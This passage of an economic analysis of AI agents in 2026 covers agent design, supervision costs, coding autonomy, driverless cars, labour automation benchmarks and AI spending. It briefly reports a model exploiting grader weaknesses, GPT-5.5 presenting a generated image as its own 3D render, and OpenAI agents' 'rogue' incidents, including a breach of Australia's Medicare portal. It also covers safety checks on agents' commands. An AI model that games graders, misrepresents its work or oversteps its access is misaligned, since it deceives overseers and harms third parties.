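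Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), a guide for the company's business customers, reports that in several companies' systems a single agent with "skills" frequently did better than a team of specialist subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. A skill is a set of instructions that the agent loads only when it needs them. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) notes that one customer measured about twice the speed, and that Anthropic doesn't name its customers.

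The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The generalist in the market carried all its instructions in one prompt, and Anthropic found that this design also did worse than an agent with skills. Qi and colleagues didn't test an agent that could load the instructions for searching filings and then load different ones for the calculation. A single agent of that kind might have been as precise as the specialists.

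The teams were also formed differently. Anthropic describes companies in which each department built its own subagent, so the system came to resemble the organisation chart. Cornelißen reports that each department then improved its own part and nobody measured the whole. In the market, agents went bankrupt unless they contributed to the final answer. A team selected that way ought to do better than one based on a company's departments.

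Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent also depends on how much information the agents have to share, as with Drexler's services. Anthropic advises online shops to use one agent, because the customer's budget, preferences and basket all belong to the same conversation. 智东西's *Anthropic"开源"电商Agent* (2026) explains that handing these details from one agent to another costs time and money and can lose some of them. It also reports Anthropic's figure of up to 35% larger baskets at shops that use its agent, but this doesn't show whether a team would have done worse. A financial question is easier to divide, because one agent can find a figure and pass it on with its source.

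Anthropic has a commercial interest in designs that depend on a capable general model, but it charges by the token, so it loses some revenue when its advice makes customers' systems cheaper. It still recommends subagents for checking work, for tasks that can run at the same time, and for jobs that would overfill one agent's memory. These subagents needn't be specialists. Willison's *Subagents* explains that a subagent in Claude Code is a fresh copy of the same agent with an empty memory and one goal.

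### Which tasks suit a specialist?

General models do best where most of the skill can be learned from public text. Bloomberg's private archive didn't make up for a weaker model, because a model can learn to read financial reports from public ones. Specialised models have a much better chance when the data are measurements, such as air pressure or the positions of atoms, or when the records are private and unlike anything on the web.

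**Ease of checking.** A computer can test a program or verify a Lean proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. This helps whoever pays for the training, and the large laboratories have spent heavily on code and mathematics. A specialist company may have more of an advantage where checking needs expertise that the laboratories lack. Harvey needed lawyers to write its criteria before it could train a model on legal work. Harvey also warns that a capable model can exploit weaknesses in the grader. The model would then get higher marks without doing better legal work.

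When the volume of work is high, savings from a specialised model can repay the cost of training it, as the earlier break-even calculation showed. Harvey's customers can ask the same questions about as many as 10,000 documents at once, so 20 questions produce 200,000 short answers in the same format. Harvey trained GLM-5.2 for this job and reports that its answers scored 3.6 points higher than those of the best alternative, and its citations 12.1 points higher, at about a tenth of the cost. Tenet, by comparison, took about 150 advanced chips two months to train, or roughly $1.1 million at an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. A firm with one unusual merger would do better to pay for a general model.

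Some jobs depend on knowing one organisation well. Harvey and the company Engram trained a small model on about 100 million tokens of invented client files so that it could answer questions without searching all the files each time. Harvey reports that the model did about as well as frontier models and cost 90% less per question. Such a model stays useful while the files stay much the same, but a firm whose files change every day would have to keep training it.

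Other jobs involve more material than one agent can take in at once. Models can generally handle about a million tokens, while a company preparing to buy another may have to review 80 million. The best existing system Harvey tried met 43.8% of the criteria on this task. Harvey then gave GLM-5.2 software for searching the files and passing parts of the work to subagents, which raised the score to 46.1%. Training the model to use that software raised the score to 60.1%, largely because it learned to delegate more.

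## When does it pay to let a system act alone?

A firm that lets an agent work unattended saves the cost of checking its work, but has to live with the mistakes a check would have caught. Let *p* be the chance of an error in a job, *L* the loss an error causes and *r* the cost of reviewing the job. If review catches every error, unattended work pays when

*p* × *L* < *r*.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of jobs and a review costs $20. If a mistake costs $500, the expected loss is $10 a job, so skipping the review is cheaper. If a mistake costs $5,000, the expected loss is $100, so the review is worth paying for. The two options break even when a mistake costs $1,000. An error rate of 0.2% would raise that figure to $10,000, so a company can leave more work to an unattended agent by making it more reliable, without adding new abilities.

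A firm can also review only some jobs. Suppose a mistake would cost $500 in 90 out of 100 jobs and $5,000 in the other ten. Reviewing every job costs $2,000, and reviewing none leads to average losses of $1,900. Reviewing only the ten risky jobs costs $200 and leaves average losses of $900 on the rest, for a total of $1,100. A product that can pick out the risky jobs is therefore worth more than one that always asks for approval or never does.

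A human reviewer must be paid and also slows the system down, so Gwern's argument for agents is strongest where speed matters.

### Coding, from autocomplete to agents

Competition has raised autonomy most clearly in programming, where tests catch many mistakes and a programmer can usually undo a bad change before it reaches customers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, previewed its Copilot assistant in June 2021. Copilot suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. GitHub began selling it to the public a year later for $10 a month, and Amazon previewed a rival in the same week. ChatGPT could write longer code on request, but the user still had to copy it, run it and report any errors.

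In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent that could plan a programming job, write the code, run it and try to fix what went wrong. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025. Within one week in May 2025, OpenAI launched its Codex agent, GitHub announced an agent for Copilot, Google opened its agent Jules to the public and Anthropic made Claude Code generally available. All four could take a description of a task and return a finished code change.

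At the end of that month, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* that engineers still had to keep these agents on "a very short leash". Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default to approve each command or file change, which led to the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode, in which software checks the commands instead, the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. One user quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., which ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed changes to review in the morning.

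Other companies now advertise the same benefit. In October, GitLab (2026), which sells software for managing programming projects, told customers that with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, their engineers could review results instead of monitoring the agent as it worked.

Agents also write much more of the code than they used to, at least in the companies that make them. According to The Decoder, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. By contrast, LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) cites an industry survey in which most teams used AI for no more than a quarter of their code, and large organisations were more cautious than start-ups.

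The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of autonomy, because a person may have directed every step. The share of code changes that still need a human to steer or contribute is a better one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts that share at about 88% for Google DeepMind, even though AI wrote more than three-quarters of the laboratory's production code. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), adds that the share of changes that staff handed over completely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, though people still checked those changes before release.

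If the share of fully delegated changes kept rising by 0.9 percentage points a month, it would take more than three and a half years to reach half, or about 16 months if it kept growing by the same proportion instead. We can't tell which is more likely from two measurements five months apart.

DeepMind's staff also still made most of the judgements about which research to pursue, how to design experiments and why a training run had gone wrong. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, credits AI with speeding up its recent work but plans to keep human oversight because he worries about losing control (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

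The harm a mistake could do helps to explain where Google still insists on long reviews. Its agents have rewritten more than 800,000 lines of code for a kernel, the central part of an operating system, where one error could affect every device that uses it. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that in October this code was still going through audits, tests and review before Google would use it.

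### How people supervise coding agents

Most users give Claude Code short tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long the agent ran before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user, and found a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

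This growth was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released a better model. The company concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them, and that some of the increase came from users learning to trust the product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions.

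But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which takes less effort per step and still lets them stop a bad run.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Claude took around 12 actions after each instruction from an expert in the subject, compared with five after one from a novice. Sessions with users of at least intermediate skill were about twice as likely to end in a success that Anthropic could verify. People who knew the subject could leave more to Claude, partly because they could tell it more exactly what they wanted.

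The rule at the start of this section assumes that review catches every error, which is far from true of people clicking through requests. If review catches only a share *c* of errors, unattended work pays when

*c* × *p* × *L* < *r*.

Anthropic measured *c* before it changed the default setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding exercise in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests.

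At a 13.6% catch rate, reviewing the job with a possible $5,000 mistake would prevent only $13.60 of the $100 expected loss, so a $20 review would no longer be worth it. This comparison is a little unfair to human reviewers, because a click takes a few seconds and somebody who spent $20 worth of time on a command would probably notice more. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects.

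People seem to pay more attention when the decision is larger. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of that difference must exist because users have little reason to object to routine commands.

An automatic check can make human review unnecessary for many more jobs. If the check costs almost nothing and catches 89% of errors, it cuts the expected loss on the $5,000 mistake from $100 to $11. Even a perfect human review would then cost more than it saved, unless a mistake cost at least about $9,000. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on.

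The company earns money when people use agents more, so it has an interest in these results. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own setting, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects.

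The check is a specialised system because it only assesses whether an action is safe. Competition to offer autonomy has therefore created demand for a narrow product that works alongside the general one.

### Driverless cars

Self-driving car companies have competed for more than a decade to build autonomous systems for one task, driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. Tesla began its own service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

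Full autonomy is unusually valuable for taxis because partial autonomy saves little money. A taxi that drives itself 99% of the time still has to carry a driver if somebody must be ready to take the wheel. Remote staff can advise Waymo's cars in confusing situations, but one person can help many cars, so the company saves most of the cost of drivers.

A mistake by a driverless car can also be very expensive. Suppose a driver costs $10 a ride and a serious crash costs $10 million. Removing the driver pays only if it causes fewer than one additional serious crash per million rides. Human drivers crash too, so a car that crashes less often than they do saves money on both drivers and crashes.

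One crash can also cost a company far more than compensation for the victim. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

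Removing the driver also moves responsibility towards the company. When a car only assists its driver, the driver usually carries much of the blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and the driver responsible for the rest, but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes the company behind the system responsible for how a car drives itself, if the government has approved the car to do so, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it.

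A company that expects to pay for crashes has good reason to improve how its cars drive before adding other abilities. Waymo has expanded to more cities and roads, but its cars still only drive. This is a case of firms competing to replace human drivers without moving towards general machine intelligence.

### Whole projects for freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can complete a whole job that someone had paid a professional to do, whereas most AI tests require only one answer or one piece of code. The researchers, who included Dan Hendrycks, came mainly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They collected 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours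 and $633.

For each project, an agent receives the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. It measures both generality and autonomy, because the agent has to finish many different kinds of project without help.

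The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The test setup improved along with the models. By mid-2026 the testers were giving each agent more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its work. The rise from 2.5% is still very large, and customers can also use better software around a model.

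A 41.3% success rate is far too low for anyone to accept the work unchecked, but it may be high enough to make an agent worth trying first. Suppose a client gives the job to an agent, checks the result and hires a freelancer only if the agent fails. If *q* is the agent's success rate, *H* the freelancer's price and *a* the cost of running the agent, this is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer when

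*a* + *r* < *q* × *H*.

For a project at the average price of $633, the agent and the check together had to cost less than $16 in October 2025. By November 2026 they could cost up to $261. For the median project, the limit rose from $5 to $83. These limits assume that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project in the mid-2026 test, so an agent that used all of it would have been too expensive for the median project, even at the later success rate.

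Checking this kind of work is also expensive. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on earlier models matched those of human judges. The automatic judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.3%. On one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering its own, much cruder 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. Software was better than people at catching dangerous commands, but much worse at deciding whether a client would accept a design.

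The index also leaves out a lot of ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required physical labour or discussions with other people, and those whose results would take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The index therefore doesn't cover talking to a customer to find out what they want.

### Will organisations keep people in control?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations have commercial reasons to keep control of AI, because a system that often fails in unexpected ways is bad for business, however impressive its best work is. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because firms have to reorganise work around it and learn where it is safe to use. People would spend less time doing the work themselves and more time specifying and supervising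 what AI does.

An agent that handles 98 common cases correctly but fails on two unusual ones has the 2% error rate from the earlier example, and its owner may not know which two it will get wrong. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) expected rare errors like these to keep AI out of settings that require very high reliability until at least 2029. They still thought AI's overall economic effect could be comparable to the internet's.

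Narayanan and Kapoor updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but think the speed at which its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on ability. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended tasks.

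Erdil and colleagues, who want to automate all work, described the cause of this problem 18 months earlier. Tests can grade an agent's code, but it is much harder to judge whether the agent understood a vague request, or whether other programmers will be able to maintain its code in five years. They thought software engineering might therefore be one of the first white-collar jobs to be partly automated and one of the last to be fully automated.

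Coding results fit this account. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, notes that the best models solved about a third of the problems on one standard coding test in mid-2024 and about 95% two years later. It also warns that clear test problems are easier than ambiguous requests in a large, badly documented system. The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with a growing gap, because much of its work is open-ended design and the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Agents are evidently improving at both kinds of task. The gap matters most when deciding whether to let them work alone, because checking open-ended work requires a skilled person and errors may not appear for months.

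Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also works best when the organisation that uses an agent bears the harm from its mistakes. In 2026, OpenAI's agents caused several incidents in which much of the harm fell on others. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. As Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

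An agent's mistake can be expensive even when its direct effects are minor, because somebody has to work out what the agent reached, secure the system and answer questions from the people whose records it holds. If the company running the agent doesn't pay for this, it will review too little of the agent's work. For the job with a 2% chance of a $5,000 mistake, a company that pays only a tenth of the loss expects to lose $10 by skipping a $20 review, so it skips the review. Other people expect to lose the remaining $90 between them. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays for the review has higher costs than rivals that skip it.

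Liability can correct this by making the company pay the full $5,000, so that it chooses the review without being ordered to. Carmakers already face close to full liability. In the case of software agents, the Australian government responded to the Medicare breach by planning tighter rules on AI.

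## What buyers spend their money on

Most of the money that American businesses spend on AI models goes to the most capable general ones. Cheaper models process about half of the text, so buyers' preferences look quite different when measured by text processed rather than money spent.

The most detailed figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 85,000 American firms. Ramp counts a firm as an AI buyer in a given month if its receipts or invoices show a payment for AI that month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Ramp, 2026) reports that 56.8% of the firms bought AI in October 2026. The count misses people who use free versions or pay for their own subscriptions.

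Ramp's token figures come from a smaller group of customers, who connect their AI accounts to its software for managing token costs. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* notes that technology firms are overrepresented in this group, so the figures probably overstate how much the typical firm uses the newest models.

Spending is also uneven. In October the top 1% of AI buyers spent a median of $10,200 per employee, while the median firm spent $16.32. About 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. Most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Decisions at a few hundred firms can therefore shift the dollar figures.

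### Tokens and dollars

Suppose a group of models accounts for a share *t* of the tokens and a share *s* of the spending. Its average price per token, relative to all the other models, is

[*s*/(1 − *s*)] ÷ [*t*/(1 − *t*)].

In the month after its launch, Claude Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent on them. A Fable token therefore cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. Shares of tokens and spending can differ much more than this. In May 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek processed 17% of the tokens on Vercel's platform, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, but received only about 1% of the spending (Vercel, 2026).

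| Models | Compared with | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Relative price per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Ramp, mid-2026) | Anthropic's other models | 6% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Ramp, mid-2026) | OpenAI's other models | 25% | 23% | 0.9 |
| Top Anthropic and OpenAI models (Ramp, September 2026) | All other models | 45% | 67.7% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek (Vercel, May 2026) | All other models | 17% | about 1% | 0.05 |

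The third row is approximate, because the token share is from the start of September and the spending share seems to cover the whole month. Sol's average price looks low for a model that was OpenAI's flagship at the time. This is probably because coding agents send a model the same files repeatedly, and developers charge much less for text that the model has already processed. An agent's average token can therefore be cheap even if the model's list price is high. The average price can also fall without anyone cutting prices, if agents account for a larger share of tokens.

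### From "tokenmaxxing" to cheaper defaults

In spring 2026 some companies encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted an engineer earning $500,000 a year to use $250,000 worth of tokens. But in May, Amazon and Meta scrapped their internal leaderboards of token use. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports a consultant's claim that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Some firms then made a cheaper model the default for all their employees.

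Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the frontier models' share of tokens then fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September, which was still higher than at the start of July. The average price per million tokens was $0.68, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Most of the growth in volume came from mid-priced models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series.

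The later figures are more mixed. The average price of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens fell from $0.76 in the week ending 25 September to $0.56 four weeks later. But the top models' share of spending rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5% in October, so buyers were not steadily abandoning the best models.

Cheaper tokens sometimes led buyers to spend more in total. Over the same four weeks, the number of tokens grew by 37.1% and spending by 8.9%, so the average price per token fell by about 21%. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* found almost no growth in token spending across August and September, even though volumes rose.

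Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, took Fable 5's slow start as a sign that buyers had reached the limit of what they would pay for better performance. That conclusion seems too strong, given the October figures. Anthropic also earned more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Its customers want newer models, though many will settle for the second most expensive one.

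### How routing works

Buyers can use different models for different requests. A router is software that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a frontier model.

Suppose a frontier model costs ten cents per request and a cheap one costs one cent. If the router sends 60% of requests to the cheap model, the average cost falls from ten cents to 4.6 cents, a saving of 54%. The frontier model handles only 40% of the requests but accounts for 87% of the spending. Routing can therefore produce the pattern in Ramp's and Vercel's data, where most of the money goes to expensive models even though cheap ones handle much of the work.

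The router also has to avoid sending hard requests to the cheap model. If the cheap model's probability of making a mistake is higher by *d*, and a mistake costs *L*, using it saves money only when *d* × *L* is less than the nine cents saved on the request. That allows up to 1.8 extra mistakes per hundred requests if a mistake costs $5, but only about one per 5,600 if it costs $500.

Ramp has a commercial interest in companies worrying about their AI bills. In August it launched a router (Ramp, 2026) that picks the cheapest model that meets a developer's quality requirement. Ramp advertises an average saving of 40%. At the prices in the example, a customer could save that much by sending 44% of its requests to the cheap model. However, Ramp has also published a good deal of evidence that cheap models haven't displaced expensive ones.

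Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of AI buyers paid in June for a platform that gives access to open-weight and Chinese models, and that 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median buyer. Ramp's *Why low-cost AI models haven’t slowed down American AI companies* adds that these firms are growing fast and still increasing their spending on the American models. So far they have mostly used cheap models for additional work.

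Large companies outside Silicon Valley describe similar arrangements. Infosys, an Indian IT services company, told Financial Express that it uses large, medium and small models for different tasks, along with fixed rules. Other executives warned that a company running an open-weight model itself must pay staff to operate and test it, which can cancel out the savings on tokens.

Routing can also be a step towards specialised models. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak, Greg Heinrich and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, estimated that a model with seven billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They suggested that companies record the requests their agents make, sort them into recurring types and fine-tune a small model for each type. A company that did this would move from one general model to a collection of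 narrow ones. Most routers today only choose among models that other companies sell.

### Cheaper models are mostly still general

Terra, Sonnet, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi are all general systems, so a company that moves its email sorting from Fable to one of them saves money but still uses a general one.

Data on truly specialised models are scarce. The clearest case is Jev, a model from the start-up TypeSafe that only answers closed questions for other software. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* gives the example of a program that sends Jev a customer's message and recent payments to check whether the customer wants a refund. Jev returns a yes or no with a degree of confidence, which the program uses to select its next action. Jev can't hold a conversation and stores nothing between requests. TypeSafe claims that it is up to 445 times cheaper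 than frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Jev gained a percentage point of adoption within a month, according to Ramp's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*. Microsoft soon released a competitor, Microsoft-Decision-1. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) lists routing, classification and verification among the new model's uses. Companies may therefore come to use a narrow model to decide when they need a general one.

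Adoption figures show how many firms pay for a product but not how much they pay. Spending figures barely register a very cheap model, even if it is heavily used. If TypeSafe's claim is right, a company could send nine out of ten requests to Jev and spend only 2% of its AI budget on it. Specialised models could therefore take over much routine work before spending figures showed it.

Jev gives only one kind of answer, but the question can be about a refund, a contract or a medical appointment. That makes it much more general than a program that only detects spam, and its buyers don't need to train a new model for each question.

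Other specialised models cost more than chatbots. Two of the fastest-growing software sellers in Ramp's data, Higgsfield AI and Runway, sell image and video generation, mostly for advertising and social media. Kharazian expects these products to push AI spending up. Customers will evidently pay a high price for a separate system when they need an unusual kind of output.

Companies can also make their own specialised models, which spending data may miss. The investment firm Bridgewater worked with the AI company Thinking Machines to fine-tune an open-weight Chinese model on how its investors approach problems. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, report that the fine-tuned model made about 30% fewer errors than frontier models at roughly a fourteenth of the cost. They think its lead could last unusually long because other developers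 don't have access to Bridgewater's private knowledge. A firm that ran such a model on rented chips might appear in Ramp's records only as a buyer of computing.

Falling prices make it harder for a specialised model to earn back its cost. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate from the investment research company Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text, at the same level of performance, fell 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. In the earlier break-even example, a separate model cost $9 million more to build than an adapted general one but saved $10 million a year in running costs at a billion uses. If that saving shrank as fast as Morningstar's price, it would total only about $5 million however long the model ran, too little to cover the extra $9 million. If the number of uses also tripled every year, the savings would total about $12 million,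 enough to cover it.

### Which work the money pays for

The models that sell best are general, but customers use them mainly for software engineering. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Much of the demand for frontier models may therefore come from people who want a model that is better at programming and would give up its unrelated abilities. They buy general models because those are the best available at code, and the other abilities are included.

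The main exception is customer support, whose share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. This suggests that companies are finding other uses for the same models. Kharazian expects support teams to rely more on cheap, fast models than on the best ones. So even if AI spreads to many more departments, this may not bring in much revenue for the most capable models.

Companies aren't yet paying much for autonomy. Ramp (2026) reported on 30 November that people still direct and supervise most of the AI use in its spending data.

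OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. OpenAI would then have a reason to economise, as its customers do now. If it earned $2 for every complaint it resolved, it would want to use the cheapest system that could do the job, which might be a specialised model. The customer wouldn't need to know which model did the work, and researchers could no longer tell from spending data.

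### One supplier or several?

Barnett's argument for general models depended on sharing the cost of training. He expected a developer with a hundredth of the leader's training computation to have almost no customers, and Ramp's dollar figures seem to fit that forecast. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of token spending and OpenAI 35.1%, leaving less than 5% for everyone else. In September, only 0.2% of firms paid Mistral, the best-known French developer.

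Google received only 1.9% of that spending, although it trains some of the most capable models in the world, so a company can have a small share without having weak models. Ramp's data suggest that Google's share is small partly because businesses use its models much less for agents.

The forecast fits usage poorly on platforms for software developers, where models behind the frontier have plenty of users but earn little from each one. Open-weight models processed more than half of the text on Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a similar platform, go to models that are not state of the art. The six models that produce most of those tokens have about 77% of the frontier's measured performance and cost 2.5% as much as Fable 5.

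Even this isn't a clean test of Barnett's forecast. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by about four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI, but their developers may have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' computing power, and they have been able to copy the leaders. The forecast may still hold for a developer that has a hundredth of the computing power and nobody to copy.

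The leaders' positions aren't secure. OpenAI's share of token spending fell by nine percentage points in the four weeks to 23 October, and Anthropic's rose by about as much. Businesses told Kharazian that their contracts with AI companies don't tie them down much, and that large customers usually have the stronger bargaining position. The share of Ramp's firms that are customers of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October. Several suppliers of general models can evidently compete for the same buyers.

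Anthropic warned in the prospectus it published in autumn 2026, before selling shares to the public, that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that risks fill nearly a third of this one. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic expects, but falling prices and easy switching make the risk look real.

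Anthropic would find such a market hard to survive because it has fixed bills. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at its pace in the first half of 2026. Sales then grew by 45% in the third quarter alone, so the burden is lighter than that comparison suggests. Other companies borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants. Roytburg reports a Morgan Stanley warning that these companies, with up to $300 billion in bonds, could struggle if token prices fall too far.

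These commitments require Anthropic to sell an enormous amount of computing, which would be difficult for a company that served only lawyers or hospitals. Most of the spending in Ramp's data is on programming, and that spending has fallen from its summer peak, so Anthropic has a strong reason to look for buyers in other trades. The commitments don't force it to build any particular product, though, because rented chips can run narrow models as well as general ones.

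## How far competition automates work in economic models

How much AI businesses buy depends on how much of their work is cheaper to automate than to leave to people. Economists usually study this with models that divide work into tasks. In an influential 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, a firm gives a task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

### When a machine is cheaper than a worker

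Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build on this approach. In their model, a firm uses a machine for a task when

ψₖ/*r* ≥ ψₗ/*w*

where ψₖ is how much of the task a machine does in an hour and *r* is what the machine costs per hour. ψₗ and *w* are the same quantities for a worker. Each side of the rule is the amount of work that a dollar buys.

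Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten insurance claims an hour, so each claim costs $3. A firm will replace the clerk with a program only if the program costs less than $3 a claim. Automation can therefore stop at any point, because a firm has no reason to automate the next task if a person does it more cheaply.

The point at which firms stop automating depends on wages. If the clerks who lose their jobs compete for the remaining work and pay falls to $15 an hour, a claim costs only $1.50 to process by hand, and the $2 program is no longer worth buying. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes this self-correction as a central part of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. New tasks for people can also replace some of the lost ones.

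The price of the machine depends partly on competition between its suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) finds that a monopolist selling AI typically charges the highest price at which firms will still adopt it. If the claims program costs one cent to run, its only supplier might charge $2.99. The clerk would still lose the job, and the supplier would take nearly all the saving. Rival suppliers would push the price towards one cent, which would also make it worthwhile to automate work that people do for much less than $3.

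Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because the two cost about the same at that point. It gains later, as the machine improves faster than the worker. They estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have. At that rate, if wages and machine prices stay the same, a machine that initially costs the same as a worker will do the task for about 45% less than the worker after 20 years.

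Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of American businesses' productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. This estimate is very rough. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic".

### Bottlenecks

Making a product usually requires many tasks, and speeding up some of them may not help much if the others stay slow. Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links".

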